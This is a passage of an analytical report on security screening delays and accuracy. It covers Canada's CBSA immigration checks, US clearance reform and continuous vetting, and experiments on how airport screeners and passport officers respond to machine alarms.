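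In March 2019, more readers at CBSA could have cleared less than half of its inventory, because CBSA had already finished its own work on 5,790 files (52%) and was waiting for CSIS. The average time CSIS took over permanent-residence files had grown more than fifteenfold in two years. By June 2020, CSIS had cut the number of files that CBSA was waiting for to 2,684. CSIS has its own analysts, so this delay may also come from people reading files, but CBSA's figures do not separate the analysts' working time from time in the queue.

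Incomplete files also cause delays. If a date or document is missing, CBSA has to ask the office that sent the file, which usually has to ask the applicant. Between 2014 and 2019, about a quarter of the files from Canada's visa office in Chandigarh, India, were incomplete, as were 18–19% of those from Guangzhou and Ho Chi Minh City.

CBSA's evaluators concluded that incomplete files had not added to the backlog, because analysts finished them faster than complete ones. In 2018–19, incomplete files took an average of 33 days and complete ones 44. This comparison is misleading because it combines file types with different time standards. Three-quarters of the incomplete files that year were for temporary visas, which had standards of 20 business days or less, while permanent-residence files had 110 calendar days. Incomplete files may have looked faster only because more of them were for temporary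 visas. A fair test would compare complete and incomplete files of the same type.

Sometimes the missing information never arrives, and analysts close the file as inconclusive. IRCC approved 81% of the 14,290 files closed this way over the five years, often because an officer without specific evidence against an applicant generally lacks grounds to refuse. These applicants waited and usually got the same outcome as they would have after a clean result.

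The agencies' computer systems also add work. IRCC, CBSA and CSIS each use a different one, and IRCC's data passes to CBSA only once, so analysts must search IRCC's system by hand to see whether a file has changed since then. CBSA's system could not read attachments such as PDF interview notes, so analysts had to open and read them. Still, 85% of the analysts who answered a survey said they received the information they needed always or most of the time. Incompatible systems probably add minutes to many files and longer to a few, so they are unlikely to explain delays of several months.

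Overly broad referral rules add unnecessary cases to the analysts' queue. One indicator required officers to refer every applicant of a certain type born in a particular country, and almost all of them were harmless. The agencies dropped this indicator in May 2018. Starting that August, they introduced new indicators that gave IRCC officers more discretion, but the evaluators found no measurable change in the share of applications referred.

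Officers had reasons to keep referring applicants. Some lacked training in the new rules, and others felt more comfortable with a second opinion on a decision that superiors would scrutinise heavily. An officer may face an inquiry for failing to refer a dangerous applicant, whereas someone else has to manage the delay caused by referring a harmless one. Nobody was checking how many risky applicants went unreferred, so neither the officers nor CBSA could tell whether a narrower rule was safe.

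Backlogs also create extra work. CBSA's regional offices run their own checks on some asylum claimants, often using the same databases and social media as the central analysts. During the worst of the delays, some regional officers came to distrust the central screening or received the results too late to use them. Some kept relying on their own checks after the backlog had shrunk.

The order in which analysts take cases affects the average wait even when the amount of work stays the same. Suppose an analyst has one file that needs 40 hours and nine that need an hour each. If the long file comes first, the average applicant waits 44.5 hours. If the short files come first, the average falls to 9.4 hours, and the applicant with the long file waits only nine hours more. McCrorie said that simple cases take days and that CBSA would probably stop handling asylum claims in order of arrival so that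 it could clear the easy ones sooner. But new easy cases keep arriving, so the complex files, which are the most likely to involve a threat, could wait indefinitely unless CBSA reserves some staff for them.

### What software could fix

Automation can address some of these causes of delay much better than others. A program can check thousands of names against databases overnight, which would save analysts much of their routine searching. But it could clear someone if the only warning in their file is in free text, such as an officer's notes. The evaluators therefore advised CBSA not to retire its old system until the new one could read text reliably.

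Better data transfer between the agencies would also save time without requiring a machine to judge anyone. Software can reject a form with an empty field before the file joins the queue, but it cannot obtain a military record that the applicant doesn't have or that Canada can't request because of poor relations with another government.

The wait for CSIS could even get longer. If CBSA finishes its part faster while CSIS works at the same speed, files will pile up at CSIS instead, as the evaluators warned. Automation also doesn't correct an over-broad rule, because a program applying the rule refers the same harmless people as an officer would. Dropping the rule requires only a decision by the agencies.

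CBSA has been working for years on a large system of this kind, called Security Screening Automation. The evaluation describes it as a C$40 million project that would compare each application with the risk indicators, so that analysts could concentrate on riskier cases. CBSA expected to finish it in 2023–24 at the earliest. By 2025 the budget had grown to C$56.6 million and the completion date had moved to 31 March 2027, a delay of at least three years, according to CBSA's *Information Technology (IT) projects with a budget of more than $1 million* (2025). The agency had spent C$40.2 million by March 2025, roughly the original budget, though the two budgets may not cover exactly the same items.

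The description of the project has also changed. The 2025 list mentions a new case management system, data sharing between the agencies, intelligence tools and performance monitoring, but not automated sorting by risk. That function may still be part of the plan, since CBSA's *Privacy impact assessment summary for Immigration National Security Screening Program* refers to a "new automated screening solution". According to the summary, however, the agency has yet to develop, test and introduce this system. The target for its safeguards, including controls on the accuracy of information used in an assessment, is 2026–27.

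CBSA postponed other improvements while it waited for the software. The evaluators had recommended that the three agencies set time standards together, taking into account how much each depends on the others. CBSA's managers agreed, but they left these standards out of the agencies' new agreement and said they would consider adding them once automation and a system for tracking the indicators were in place. They expected automation to help CBSA meet its standards even during a surge, but the next surge came before automation was in place.

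A growing queue of mostly harmless people suggests overreliance on human judgement but does not prove it, and CBSA has not published a trial showing that its software can find the few cases that analysts would flag. The evidence against some of its past practices is stronger. Analysts repeated checks, reviewed people whom a bad rule had sent them, and waited 25 days to close certain files. CBSA could have ended all three practices years earlier without such a trial, because ending them did not require relying on software to judge cases.

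### What the time buys

McCrorie opposed a fixed deadline for security screening. He argued that when a complex case involves national security, analysts need time to get it right "so that person does not come to this country". An unfavourable recommendation also has to stand up in court. Applicants brought 292 legal challenges to refusals on security grounds between 2014 and 2019, and won 36 of them. In half of the 292 cases, the government agreed to decide again without waiting for a judgment.

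Of the 433,133 people who received a favourable recommendation over those five years, only 295 (0.07%) later faced immigration enforcement on security or related grounds. Almost half of the 295 were alleged members of organisations involved in terrorism.

However, this measure counts only people whom the authorities later identified and acted against, so a spy who was never caught would count as a screening success. It also can't separate an analyst's mistake from something that happened, or came to light, after the screening. And CBSA collected the data in 2020, when some of these people had been in Canada for little more than a year.

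The evaluation also found that IRCC admitted some people against CBSA's advice, either in the national interest or because its officers disagreed with the recommendation. None of them later faced enforcement on these grounds. This may be because the group was small and many of its members were on short visits, which gave the authorities little time or reason to act. It is less likely that the people whom analysts flagged were no more dangerous than those whom they cleared. Either way, enforcement figures cannot show that careful screening works, let alone that slow screening works better than fast screening.

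The figures can miss cases like that of Ahmed Eldidi. In July 2024, police arrested him and his son Mostafa near Toronto and accused them of planning an attack for Islamic State. They also charged the father over an assault abroad in 2015, allegedly on the group's behalf. He had arrived on a visitor visa in 2018, claimed asylum that year, received protection in 2019 and become a citizen two months before his arrest. In the 2020 data, someone with that history would have counted as a success. Later immigration enforcement figures might also have left him out, because Canada cannot deport a citizen without first revoking the citizenship.

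If the charges are true, officials failed to recognise a serious threat at several stages. Critics of fast processing can fairly point to the case, since the father made his asylum claim when CBSA was struggling with its backlog. A longer review might have stopped him if the agencies already held the relevant information or could have found it with more searching. Otherwise, an analyst with another month would probably have reached the same result.

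The benefit of a longer check also depends on where the applicant is. A visa applicant abroad usually stays out of Canada until the screening ends, so delay protects the country but burdens the applicant. Asylum claimants, who make up about half of the people in CBSA's inventory, are already in Canada, so a slow check could leave a dangerous person unidentified there for months. The evaluators also noted that if CBSA had not finished after six months, the refugee board could hold the hearing without a screening result and might grant protection to someone whom the law should exclude.

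## Can automated checks cut delay while people still make the hard decisions?

The United States has tried for years to speed up security clearances, which determine who may see classified information, by having software approve cases that raise no concerns and people decide the difficult ones. In mid-2019, the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 356 days (Government Executive, 2019). For early 2026, a similar official measure was 148 days. Automated checks contributed to the improvement, but much of the early progress came from hiring investigators and changing the rules.

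### From the form to the decision

After a candidate completes the questionnaire, investigators combine record searches with fieldwork. Fieldwork is slower because investigators interview the candidate and people who know them. A Secret clearance depends mostly on records unless they reveal a problem, while a Top Secret clearance normally requires interviews too. An adjudicator then reads the file and decides. Intelligence agencies may add a polygraph and a psychological examination, and the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives their average processing time as nine to twelve months.

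The *2018 State of the Security Clearance Process* (2018), from ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with security clearances, gives official processing times in days for defence staff and contractors that year.

| | Application | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 19 | 171 | 34 | 224 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 466 | 48 | 534 |

Software that made every adjudication instant would have shortened the Top Secret process by only 9% and the Secret process by 15%, because the investigation took most of the time. The investigative work that needed people was the hardest to speed up.

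### How the queue grew

The delays of 2018 began at the end of 2014, when the government stopped using USIS, a private company that supplied most of its investigators. That removed about 4,500 people, or 64% of the investigative workforce, according to Phalen (2018), who directed the National Background Investigations Bureau, a forerunner of DCSA. The number of unfinished investigations rose from 190,700 in August 2014 to 710,800 in February 2018, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It peaked at about 725,000 that April.

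Calling the whole figure a backlog, as officials and reporters often did, exaggerates the problem. As Phalen (2018) told Congress that December, the figure counted "investigative products", including simple record checks. The bureau also needed a working inventory of roughly 200,000 to keep its investigators supplied with cases, so the excess was about 525,000.

The backlog still kept many people out of their jobs. About 275,000 people were waiting in December 2018, and 110,000 of them were already working on temporary clearances, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Backlog of Security Clearance Investigations Decreasing*. Earlier that year, 79,000 Air Force staff had been waiting. The standard price agencies pay for each investigation leaves out the cost of an empty post or of an employee who cannot yet do classified work.

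### Staff, rules and software

By June 2020 the inventory had fallen to 188,000. DCSA's *Report on the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's Personnel Vetting Mission* (2020) credits changes to the investigative standards, redesigned procedures and a larger workforce. It does not show how much each contributed, though the dates allow a rough judgement.

The inventory stopped growing in the second half of 2017 and stayed near 710,000 for months. By then the bureau had hired more investigators and added fieldwork contracts, although GAO criticised it for having no plan to reduce the backlog. The extra staff probably stopped the growth. The decline began only after June 2018, when the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Personnel Management relaxed some requirements in a joint memorandum. Within about three months the inventory fell to 657,000, and FAS's *Backlog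 of Security Clearance Investigations Declines* attributed the fall to the new guidance. This explanation is plausible for the initial drop of 68,000, because removing required work can shrink an inventory much faster than hiring can.

Most of the decline came later, as the enlarged workforce kept completing more cases than it received. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Program Finally Sees Bright Spot as NBIB Reduces Backlog* (2018) reported that the bureau had 8,800 investigators by December 2018. Phalen's earlier figures imply that it had about 7,000 before it lost the contractor. GovCIO Media's *NBIB Drastically Cuts Backlog Amid Merger with DOD* reported that Phalen credited the larger workforce with much of the gain. The bureau also set up regional hubs where investigators could interview people without driving from one appointment to the next.

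Automation's contribution is harder to establish. A second memorandum, in February 2020, let agencies treat some staff enrolled in automated record checks as having met the reinvestigation requirement. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2021) reports that intelligence officials partly credited both memorandums for the smaller inventory. But DCSA's inventory had already reached its normal working level in late 2019, so the second memorandum can only have helped keep it there. The bureau was introducing continuous checks before then, and they may have spared investigators some work, but the official accounts give no number.

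The Defense Department's adjudication office had its own queue, which fell from 202,000 pending actions in February 2019 to about 76,000 in May 2020. DCSA attributes the reduction to overtime, efficiency studies and new software. The office also got permission to postpone decisions on low-risk reinvestigations if it immediately enrolled those employees in automated checks.

### Approving clean files by rule

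Electronic adjudication approves clean files and leaves the rest to adjudicators, so it is limited by how few files are perfectly clean. Even the looser rules that Baweja and colleagues tried passed only 12.4% of Secret-level cases.

If the looser rules had applied to all Secret cases in 2018, one applicant in eight would have skipped the 34 days of adjudication, reducing the average wait across all applicants by about four days out of 224. Adjudicators would also have had fewer files to read, which might have shortened the wait slightly for other applicants. The current version of the service, eVetting, gets people to work "weeks faster", according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees clearance reform. By spring 2026, 39 of a planned 68 agencies were using it.

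Agencies save much more time by letting people start before the investigation is over. For a preliminary determination, the agency uses the questionnaire, fingerprints and a few of the most informative record checks to decide whether the candidate can start work. In spring 2026 this took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk posts, which include those needing a Secret clearance, compared with about 82 days for the full process. For high-risk posts, which include those needing Top Secret, it took 24 days compared with about 146. Around 80% of new staff start on a preliminary determination, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That share is uncertain, because only about half of agencies had recently supplied data and the council could not audit them.

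DCSA is now extending this approach with software. According to *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* (Overbaugh, 2026), testimony from the agency's acting director, automated rules will grant interim Secret clearances to eligible people while they await a full investigation. The wait is shorter because the agency accepts a different risk. If an interview in the third month turns up a serious problem, the employee may already have had two months of access to secrets.

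Early starts do not help everyone. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

### Replacing the five-year check

People with clearances used to undergo a new investigation about every five years. Continuous vetting replaces most of these reinvestigations with automated searches of credit, criminal, travel and other records, run daily or monthly depending on the database. When a search finds a possible problem, the system raises an alert. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*, DCSA staff check that the alert is valid, and investigators and adjudicators then gather facts and decide what to do. They may help the employee resolve a debt, for example, or suspend the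 clearance.

Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations, the old method, in the first quarter of 2025 but only 73 in the second quarter of 2026. DCSA retired the product at the end of June.

Continuous vetting spares investigators a great deal of work. About 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of all enrollees (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*), which implies a total of about 3.8 million people. Reinvestigating all of them every five years would mean about 760,000 cases a year, more than the 569,200 Secret and Top Secret investigations that DCSA conducted in fiscal year 2025.

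In exchange, the agencies have to deal with alerts. The number needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony from a GAO director. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job board for people with clearances, reports that the number has been falling more recently. It calculates that there were 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people in late 2025, which over a year would be about one alert for every 22 people.

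The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported a far higher figure, more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter. The figure probably includes raw matches that other agencies leave out. DHS classed 92% of the alerts as low-risk, 6% as medium-risk and 2% (about 10,000) as high-risk. The average review took 13 days, so with about 5,500 new alerts a day, roughly 71,000 were open at any time.

An unresolved alert can delay someone who has done nothing wrong. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts had prevented some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. DCSA replied that it has had trouble reaching some of the people involved.

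Following up on alerts also takes investigators' time away from new applicants. DCSA's inventory fell to about 98,000 in January 2026, then rose to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter. (The council's main report gives 121,000 for that quarter, apparently using a different count.) During the quarter, follow-up investigations of alerts grew from 9,000 to 27,000, which could explain up to a third of the rise since January. The council also blames a surge in requests from the military and other agencies. An agency that budgets only for the automated searches will have too few investigators to follow up on the alerts.

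According to *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*, from the same job board, nobody publishes how often an alert ends in action against the employee. Without that share, outsiders cannot calculate the alerts' positive predictive value or judge whether 13 days of review is worthwhile. GAO recommended in 2017 that the Director of National Intelligence develop measures of how well the automated checks perform. Four years later, officials said they would wait until the system was fully in place before developing them.

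### Faster before the new computer system

Many of these reforms depend on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system the Defense Department began building in 2016, a year after hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people from the old systems. The department planned to finish NBIS in 2019, then in 2023, and paused the project in early 2024. At a Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) hearing, a senator called its recent progress a disaster. DCSA now plans to modernise the old systems instead of replacing them entirely. It expects to complete development by the end of fiscal year 2027 and switch off the old infrastructure the year after. The delay is even longer than that of Canada's screening software.

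From 2017 to 2024 the department spent $2.4 billion, about $1.1 billion of it on developing NBIS and the rest on keeping the old systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. At least 46% of the NBIS milestones in the reform plan slipped between April 2025 and January 2026.

The planned spending comes to about $310 million a year, or roughly $310 for each of the about one million investigations DCSA does annually, excluding quick criminal-history checks. Assuming an investigator costs $150,000 a year, the same money would pay for about 2,100 investigators. To be a better use of the money, NBIS has to save more time than those investigators would. DCSA could not simply hire them instead, though, because investigators also need working computers.

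Clearances became faster while NBIS was still unfinished. The council's progress report gives these average times in days, from start to finish, for the fastest 90% of cases.

| | Moderate risk (includes Secret) | High risk (includes Top Secret) |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 122 | 206 |
| July–September 2025 | 109 | 220 |
| January–March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| April–June 2026 (projected) | 82 | 146 |
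| Target | 40 | 75 |

The improvement followed a fall in DCSA's inventory from just over 290,000 cases in September 2024 to about 100,000 in January 2026. The council credits DCSA's reforms of the investigation process but does not say how much came from software. The numbers should be treated with caution, since Czyz noted that more than 60% of the fiscal 2024 timeliness data that GAO examined were inaccurate or incomplete.

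Measuring only the fastest 90% also leaves out the hard cases. In spring 2026, high-risk investigations averaged 67 days on that measure but 82 days when the council counted all of them, so the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days, more than three times as long as the rest. Some of those people may have had missing records or been hard to reach, but cases that need careful human work would also fall in this group.

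DCSA has also begun to use AI inside the process. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described using it "to make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human". The reduction from "months to hours" can apply only to parts of the work, since whole investigations still took weeks or months that spring. Small decisions can still matter, because if the software wrongly treats two debts as one or drops a foreign contact as irrelevant, an adjudicator who sees only the result may have no reason to look further.

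### What records miss

Critics can object that continuous vetting checks people more often but less deeply, because a database contains only what some institution has recorded. It may show an arrest, an unpaid loan or a trip abroad, but probably not heavy drinking, a grudge against an employer or a secret relationship with a foreign official. A neighbour or a former spouse might mention these in an interview. A spy who is paid in cash may even have an excellent credit record.

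Pressure to shorten queues makes this worry more serious. In 2013 a contractor with a Secret clearance killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. ClearanceJobs complained in 2018 that gaps in investigations became a priority after the shooting, but that "once they became an inconvenience, standards were compromised". As one example, it noted that the government had lengthened the interval between Top Secret reinvestigations to six years because of the backlog.

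That example also supports automated checks. With a six-year interval, an employee arrested at a random point in the cycle would not be reinvestigated for three years on average, unless someone reported the arrest first. A monthly search could find the arrest within weeks. Agencies that GAO surveyed named access to real-time information as the main benefit of the reforms. Under the new system, investigators still follow up alerts, and contractors' employees must submit a new questionnaire every five years, as DCSA (2026) announced.

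This reply is convincing for events that leave a record, but much weaker for those that don't. No alert will prompt an investigator to ask about them, and a questionnaire relies on the honesty of the person under suspicion. How much this matters depends on how often the old interviews found something serious that records had missed. DCSA could measure that by reinvestigating a random sample of enrolled employees in the old way. In its 2026 strategy, DCSA promises to "prove the quality behind" its faster processing, so it evidently regards the question as open.

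The agency may already hold some of the evidence. In 2019 it postponed adjudications for low-risk employees who had just been through a traditional reinvestigation and were also enrolled in automated checks. Adjudicators finished all of these cases by the end of that year. Comparing the problems found in the reinvestigations with the automated alerts on the same people would show what each method had missed, at least among employees officials already considered low-risk. DCSA told Congress that the adjudications were complete, but not how many of those employees lost their clearances.

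## How accurate are officers alone, and with a machine's alarms?

The clearance agencies have published little about how often their investigators or their software miss a real problem. Psychologists have measured misses in two simpler screening tasks, searching X-ray images of bags and comparing faces with identity photographs. Trained officers make many errors at both when they work alone. A machine's alarms can help them considerably, but when most alarms are false, officers also dismiss many of the correct ones.

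### Searching for something that is almost never there

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to this rare-target effect in 2005 with laboratory searches by volunteers. Untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

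Part of the reason is that people stop looking sooner. An officer who has just cleared several hundred harmless bags has learned that a quick "no" is usually right. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, compares searches in which 2% of images contain a target with searches in which half do. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide faster that nothing is there. They also become more reluctant to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but find fewer real threats.

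Some laboratory misses may only be slips. Volunteers who answer too fast sometimes realise that they saw the target, and can correct their last answer if the experimenter lets them. An officer who can stop the belt also has an opportunity to correct a slip, so the effect might be weaker at a checkpoint.

Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained US checkpoint officers. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes the 2013 experiment, in which officers searched five sets of bag images for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were scarce in every set except the fourth. The officers found a larger share of the threats in that set, so their training had not removed the effect of scarcity. Some of the improvement lasted into the fifth set, when threats were scarce again.

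How often an item appears also affects how often people find it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not officers and were not looking for real threats, but guns are also rare at checkpoints. The TSA finds about seven per million passengers, far below the game's 0.15% threshold, which equals 1,500 per million.

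Researchers have had little success in getting people to search more thoroughly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, such as showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at, splitting the image in two, and making people wait before answering. Having a second person search the same image has given mixed results and may cost too much to use in practice.

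Extra practice targets help people find rare ones. In the team's first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. The researchers then added 50 displays in which Ts were much more common, and told the students after each one whether they had been right. Detection improved in the ordinary displays too, and false alarms remained rare. The students took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no T.

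Many countries already require something similar at airports. Software projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the image of a real bag, and an officer who spots it immediately sees a message that it was a test. In later experiments by Becker and colleagues, students who searched for both Ts and Os improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the practice displays. Officers who see many fictitious guns may therefore get better at finding guns without getting much better at finding knives.

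Covert tests of real checkpoints have produced far worse results than laboratory studies. In a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security, checkpoints failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. *Individual differences* gives 95% as a miss rate for baggage screeners, but an item can also get through because a machine fails to raise an alarm or a colleague searches the bag carelessly. The test result describes the whole checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether better officers or better machines would have stopped more.

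Quieter working conditions might also help. Brussels Airport tried moving the officers who view images into a separate room, away from the bustle of the checkpoint, and Live Science reported that its success rate rose by 16%. This was a pilot at one airport, and something else may have changed at the same time.

### Comparing a stranger with a photograph

Passport officers must decide whether a photograph shows the person in front of them. People are good at this only when they know the face. They get 10% to 20% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces wrong, even with good photographs taken on the same day, according to *Matching Faces Against the Clock*.

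Passport officers accepted 14% of false photographs and rejected 6% of valid ones in a test at the Sydney Passport Office. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) describes the test, which took place on a normal working day. Thirty officers took part, and 34 students came up to their desks in turn. For each student, the officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed that person. The students did not know whether the photograph was theirs, so they could not give the answer away by looking nervous.

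This test was easier than real work in some respects. The valid photographs were only a few days old, and each false one came from a small, varied group of students, whereas a real impostor can look for a passport whose owner closely resembles them. About half of the photographs were also false. Officers at a real counter almost never meet an impostor, so they will miss a larger share of impostors if the rare-target effect also applies to faces.

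The same arithmetic applies to people's false alarms as to a machine's. If officers performed as they did in Sydney and checked 10,000 travellers, one of them an impostor, they would wrongly challenge about 600 genuine travellers and have an 86% chance of catching the impostor. No busy border could tolerate that many challenges, so working officers probably accept more doubtful faces, including more impostors, than the officers in the experiment did.

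The officers had been in the job for more than eight years on average, but the veterans were no more accurate than the recruits. In another test, which used pairs of photographs, 27 officers performed about as well overall as 38 students but took much longer. On a standard face-matching test, officers scored 79%, slightly below the general public's 81%. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely find out whether a decision was right, so they have little to learn from. Some officers made no errors, however, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%. An agency could therefore gain more by choosing people who are good at the task than by retaining people with long service.

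*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people became less able, over a single long session, to notice that two photographs showed different people, the error that lets an impostor through. Time pressure also reduced accuracy. *Face matching in a long task* reports that neither enforced rest nor switching desks could maintain accuracy. A manager who hurries officers to shorten a queue may therefore let more impostors through, and the waiting times won't show it.

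This weakness remains when an officer has to compare the faces that face recognition software finds. A passport agency can use the software to find out whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name. The software lists similar faces from the agency's database, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports a test of this task with real passport photographs. Officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day made errors on about half the lists, no better than untrained students. The paper recommends halving the software's benchmark accuracy to estimate the accuracy an agency will get in these conditions.

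### How officers respond to alarms

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) had 122 airport screeners search simulated X-ray images in which software drew frames around possible explosives. The researchers varied the software's accuracy (the share of all images it judged correctly), positive predictive value and sensitivity.

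Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a machine or a person separates threats from harmless cases:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A machine that flags 90% of threats and 10% of harmless bags has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. One that flags both equally often has a d′ of 0, because its alarms carry no information. A machine can be highly accurate without distinguishing threats from harmless bags. If one bag in a million contains a bomb, a machine that never raises an alarm is 99.9999% accurate.

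Alarms added little when the screeners performed well without them and were confident in their answers. When the screeners performed less well alone, a machine with a high d′ helped a great deal. But whether they acted on an alarm depended on the machine's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that were correct. When this share was only 30% and the machine wrongly flagged 20% of harmless images, the screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

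Because seven alarms in ten were wrong, a screener who saw nothing suspicious inside the frame and wanted to be right as often as possible would usually clear the bag. When a target is easy, the screener can see the threat and doesn't have to rely on the alarm. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving officers clear instructions on how to respond to alarms whenever fewer than half of them are correct.

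*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) estimates that fictitious threats and covert tests raise the share of bags with an apparent threat to between 2% and 4%. Suppose 3% of bags contained a bomb, and the machine detected 90% of bombs and wrongly flagged 6% of other bags, which is the top of the range for modern equipment of its type. Only 32% of its alarms would be correct, close to the level at which the screeners ignored half of the correct alarms. Without the fictitious threats and tests, almost every alarm would be false.

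In the same team's 2022 experiment, 100 screeners searched either easier or harder images, some of them with help from a detector that found 75% of the bombs and wrongly flagged 9% of the other images. The detector judged 90% of all images correctly, but because only 4.2% of them contained a bomb, just 27% of its alarms would be correct. The alarms improved detection on the easier images. On the harder ones, screeners ignored many alarms and missed many bombs, including most of those the detector hadn't flagged. They seemed to trust the detector too little when it raised an alarm and too much when it didn't.

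Huegli and colleagues attribute those last misses to overreliance, but they cannot establish this because no group searched the harder images without a machine. The screeners may have been unable to see those bombs, and might have missed them just as often without the software.

### Alarms in the wrong place

An explosives detector sometimes draws a frame around a harmless object in a bag that has a knife elsewhere. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested whether such an alarm draws the officer's attention away from the knife. They recruited 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 images and had 15 seconds per image, the limit at many airports. About a quarter of the images contained a bomb, a gun or a knife.

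For every group, the detector marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. One group got all its wrong alarms on harmless bags, another got them all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a third got 16 of each.

Screeners with misplaced alarms missed knives about 8 percentage points more often. In the group whose wrong alarms were all misplaced, only half of the knife images had a misplaced alarm, so if these alarms caused the whole difference, each raised the chance of missing the knife by about 16 points. A screener who has examined the frame and dismissed it may feel that the search of the bag is finished. Misplaced alarms had a smaller effect on the detection of guns, which are easier to see.

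The group that saw a mixture of wrong alarms did no better on knives than the group that saw only misplaced alarms, although it saw half as many misplaced alarms. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only misplaced alarms learned to treat a wrong alarm as a hint to look elsewhere in the bag. A wrong alarm gave no such hint in the mixed group, which saw both kinds of error, as users of real detectors do.

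These screeners did not simply follow the machine, though, and accepted correct alarms much more often than wrong ones. They also found between 90% and 93% of the bombs with a machine that marked only 75%, so they must have found at least 60% of those it missed. This differs sharply from the results with the harder images of 2022, most likely because trained screeners could recognise these bombs by eye. The alarms were also correct more often, 60% of the time.

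The harm is probably greater at a real checkpoint than in the experiment, because threats there are much rarer and officers search less thoroughly. Asking officers whether they trust a machine may also not reveal how its alarms affect them. The three groups gave the machine nearly the same low trust score, about 3 out of 7, although the misplaced alarms had affected what they found.

Huegli and colleagues would send every bag that raises an alarm to a second search and still have an officer examine the images for guns, knives and bombs. The officer could not dismiss an alarm but would still look for what the machine had missed, which nobody does in alarm-only viewing.

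### When people make a good machine worse

An agency might try to keep officers' trust by having the machine indicate how certain each judgement is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this in a simulated subway checkpoint with 18 graduate students. The students had nine seconds to search each image, and 30% of the images contained a forbidden item. One alarm had two messages, "Danger" and "Safe". A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain judgements. The machine was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

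With the two-message alarm, the students and the machine together always did better than the machine alone, but the students contributed less as the machine improved. The table gives the d′ values, and those in the last column are calculated from the percentage gains that Zhou reports.

| Machine's judgements that were correct | Machine alone | Students with the two-message alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 |
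| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 |

When the students used the graded alarm with the best machine, their average d′ fell to 1.87, roughly that of a machine that is right 82% of the time. Their machine was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by following it on every image.

The uncertain messages cannot explain the whole drop, because they appeared on only about 16 images in 100. A student who tossed a coin on those 16 and followed the machine on the other 84 would have reached a d′ of about 2.4. The students probably overruled some of the confident messages too. Perhaps seeing "Warning" on some images led them to doubt "Danger" on others.

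This result should be replicated before anyone designs an alarm around it. Only six students worked with each machine, so one or two poor performers could have produced the result, and none of the students were professional screeners. Zhou also excluded a student who scored below the machine, reasoning that he had probably misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But scoring below the machine was one of the outcomes under study, so the exclusion may have hidden part of the effect.

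The students also tried an arrangement that hid every image the machine judged safe. Those with the 70% machine found this arrangement unacceptable, while those with the 90% machine rated it the most trustworthy of the three. Most of these differences in ratings were too small to be statistically reliable, but their direction makes sense.

### Cadets and the public

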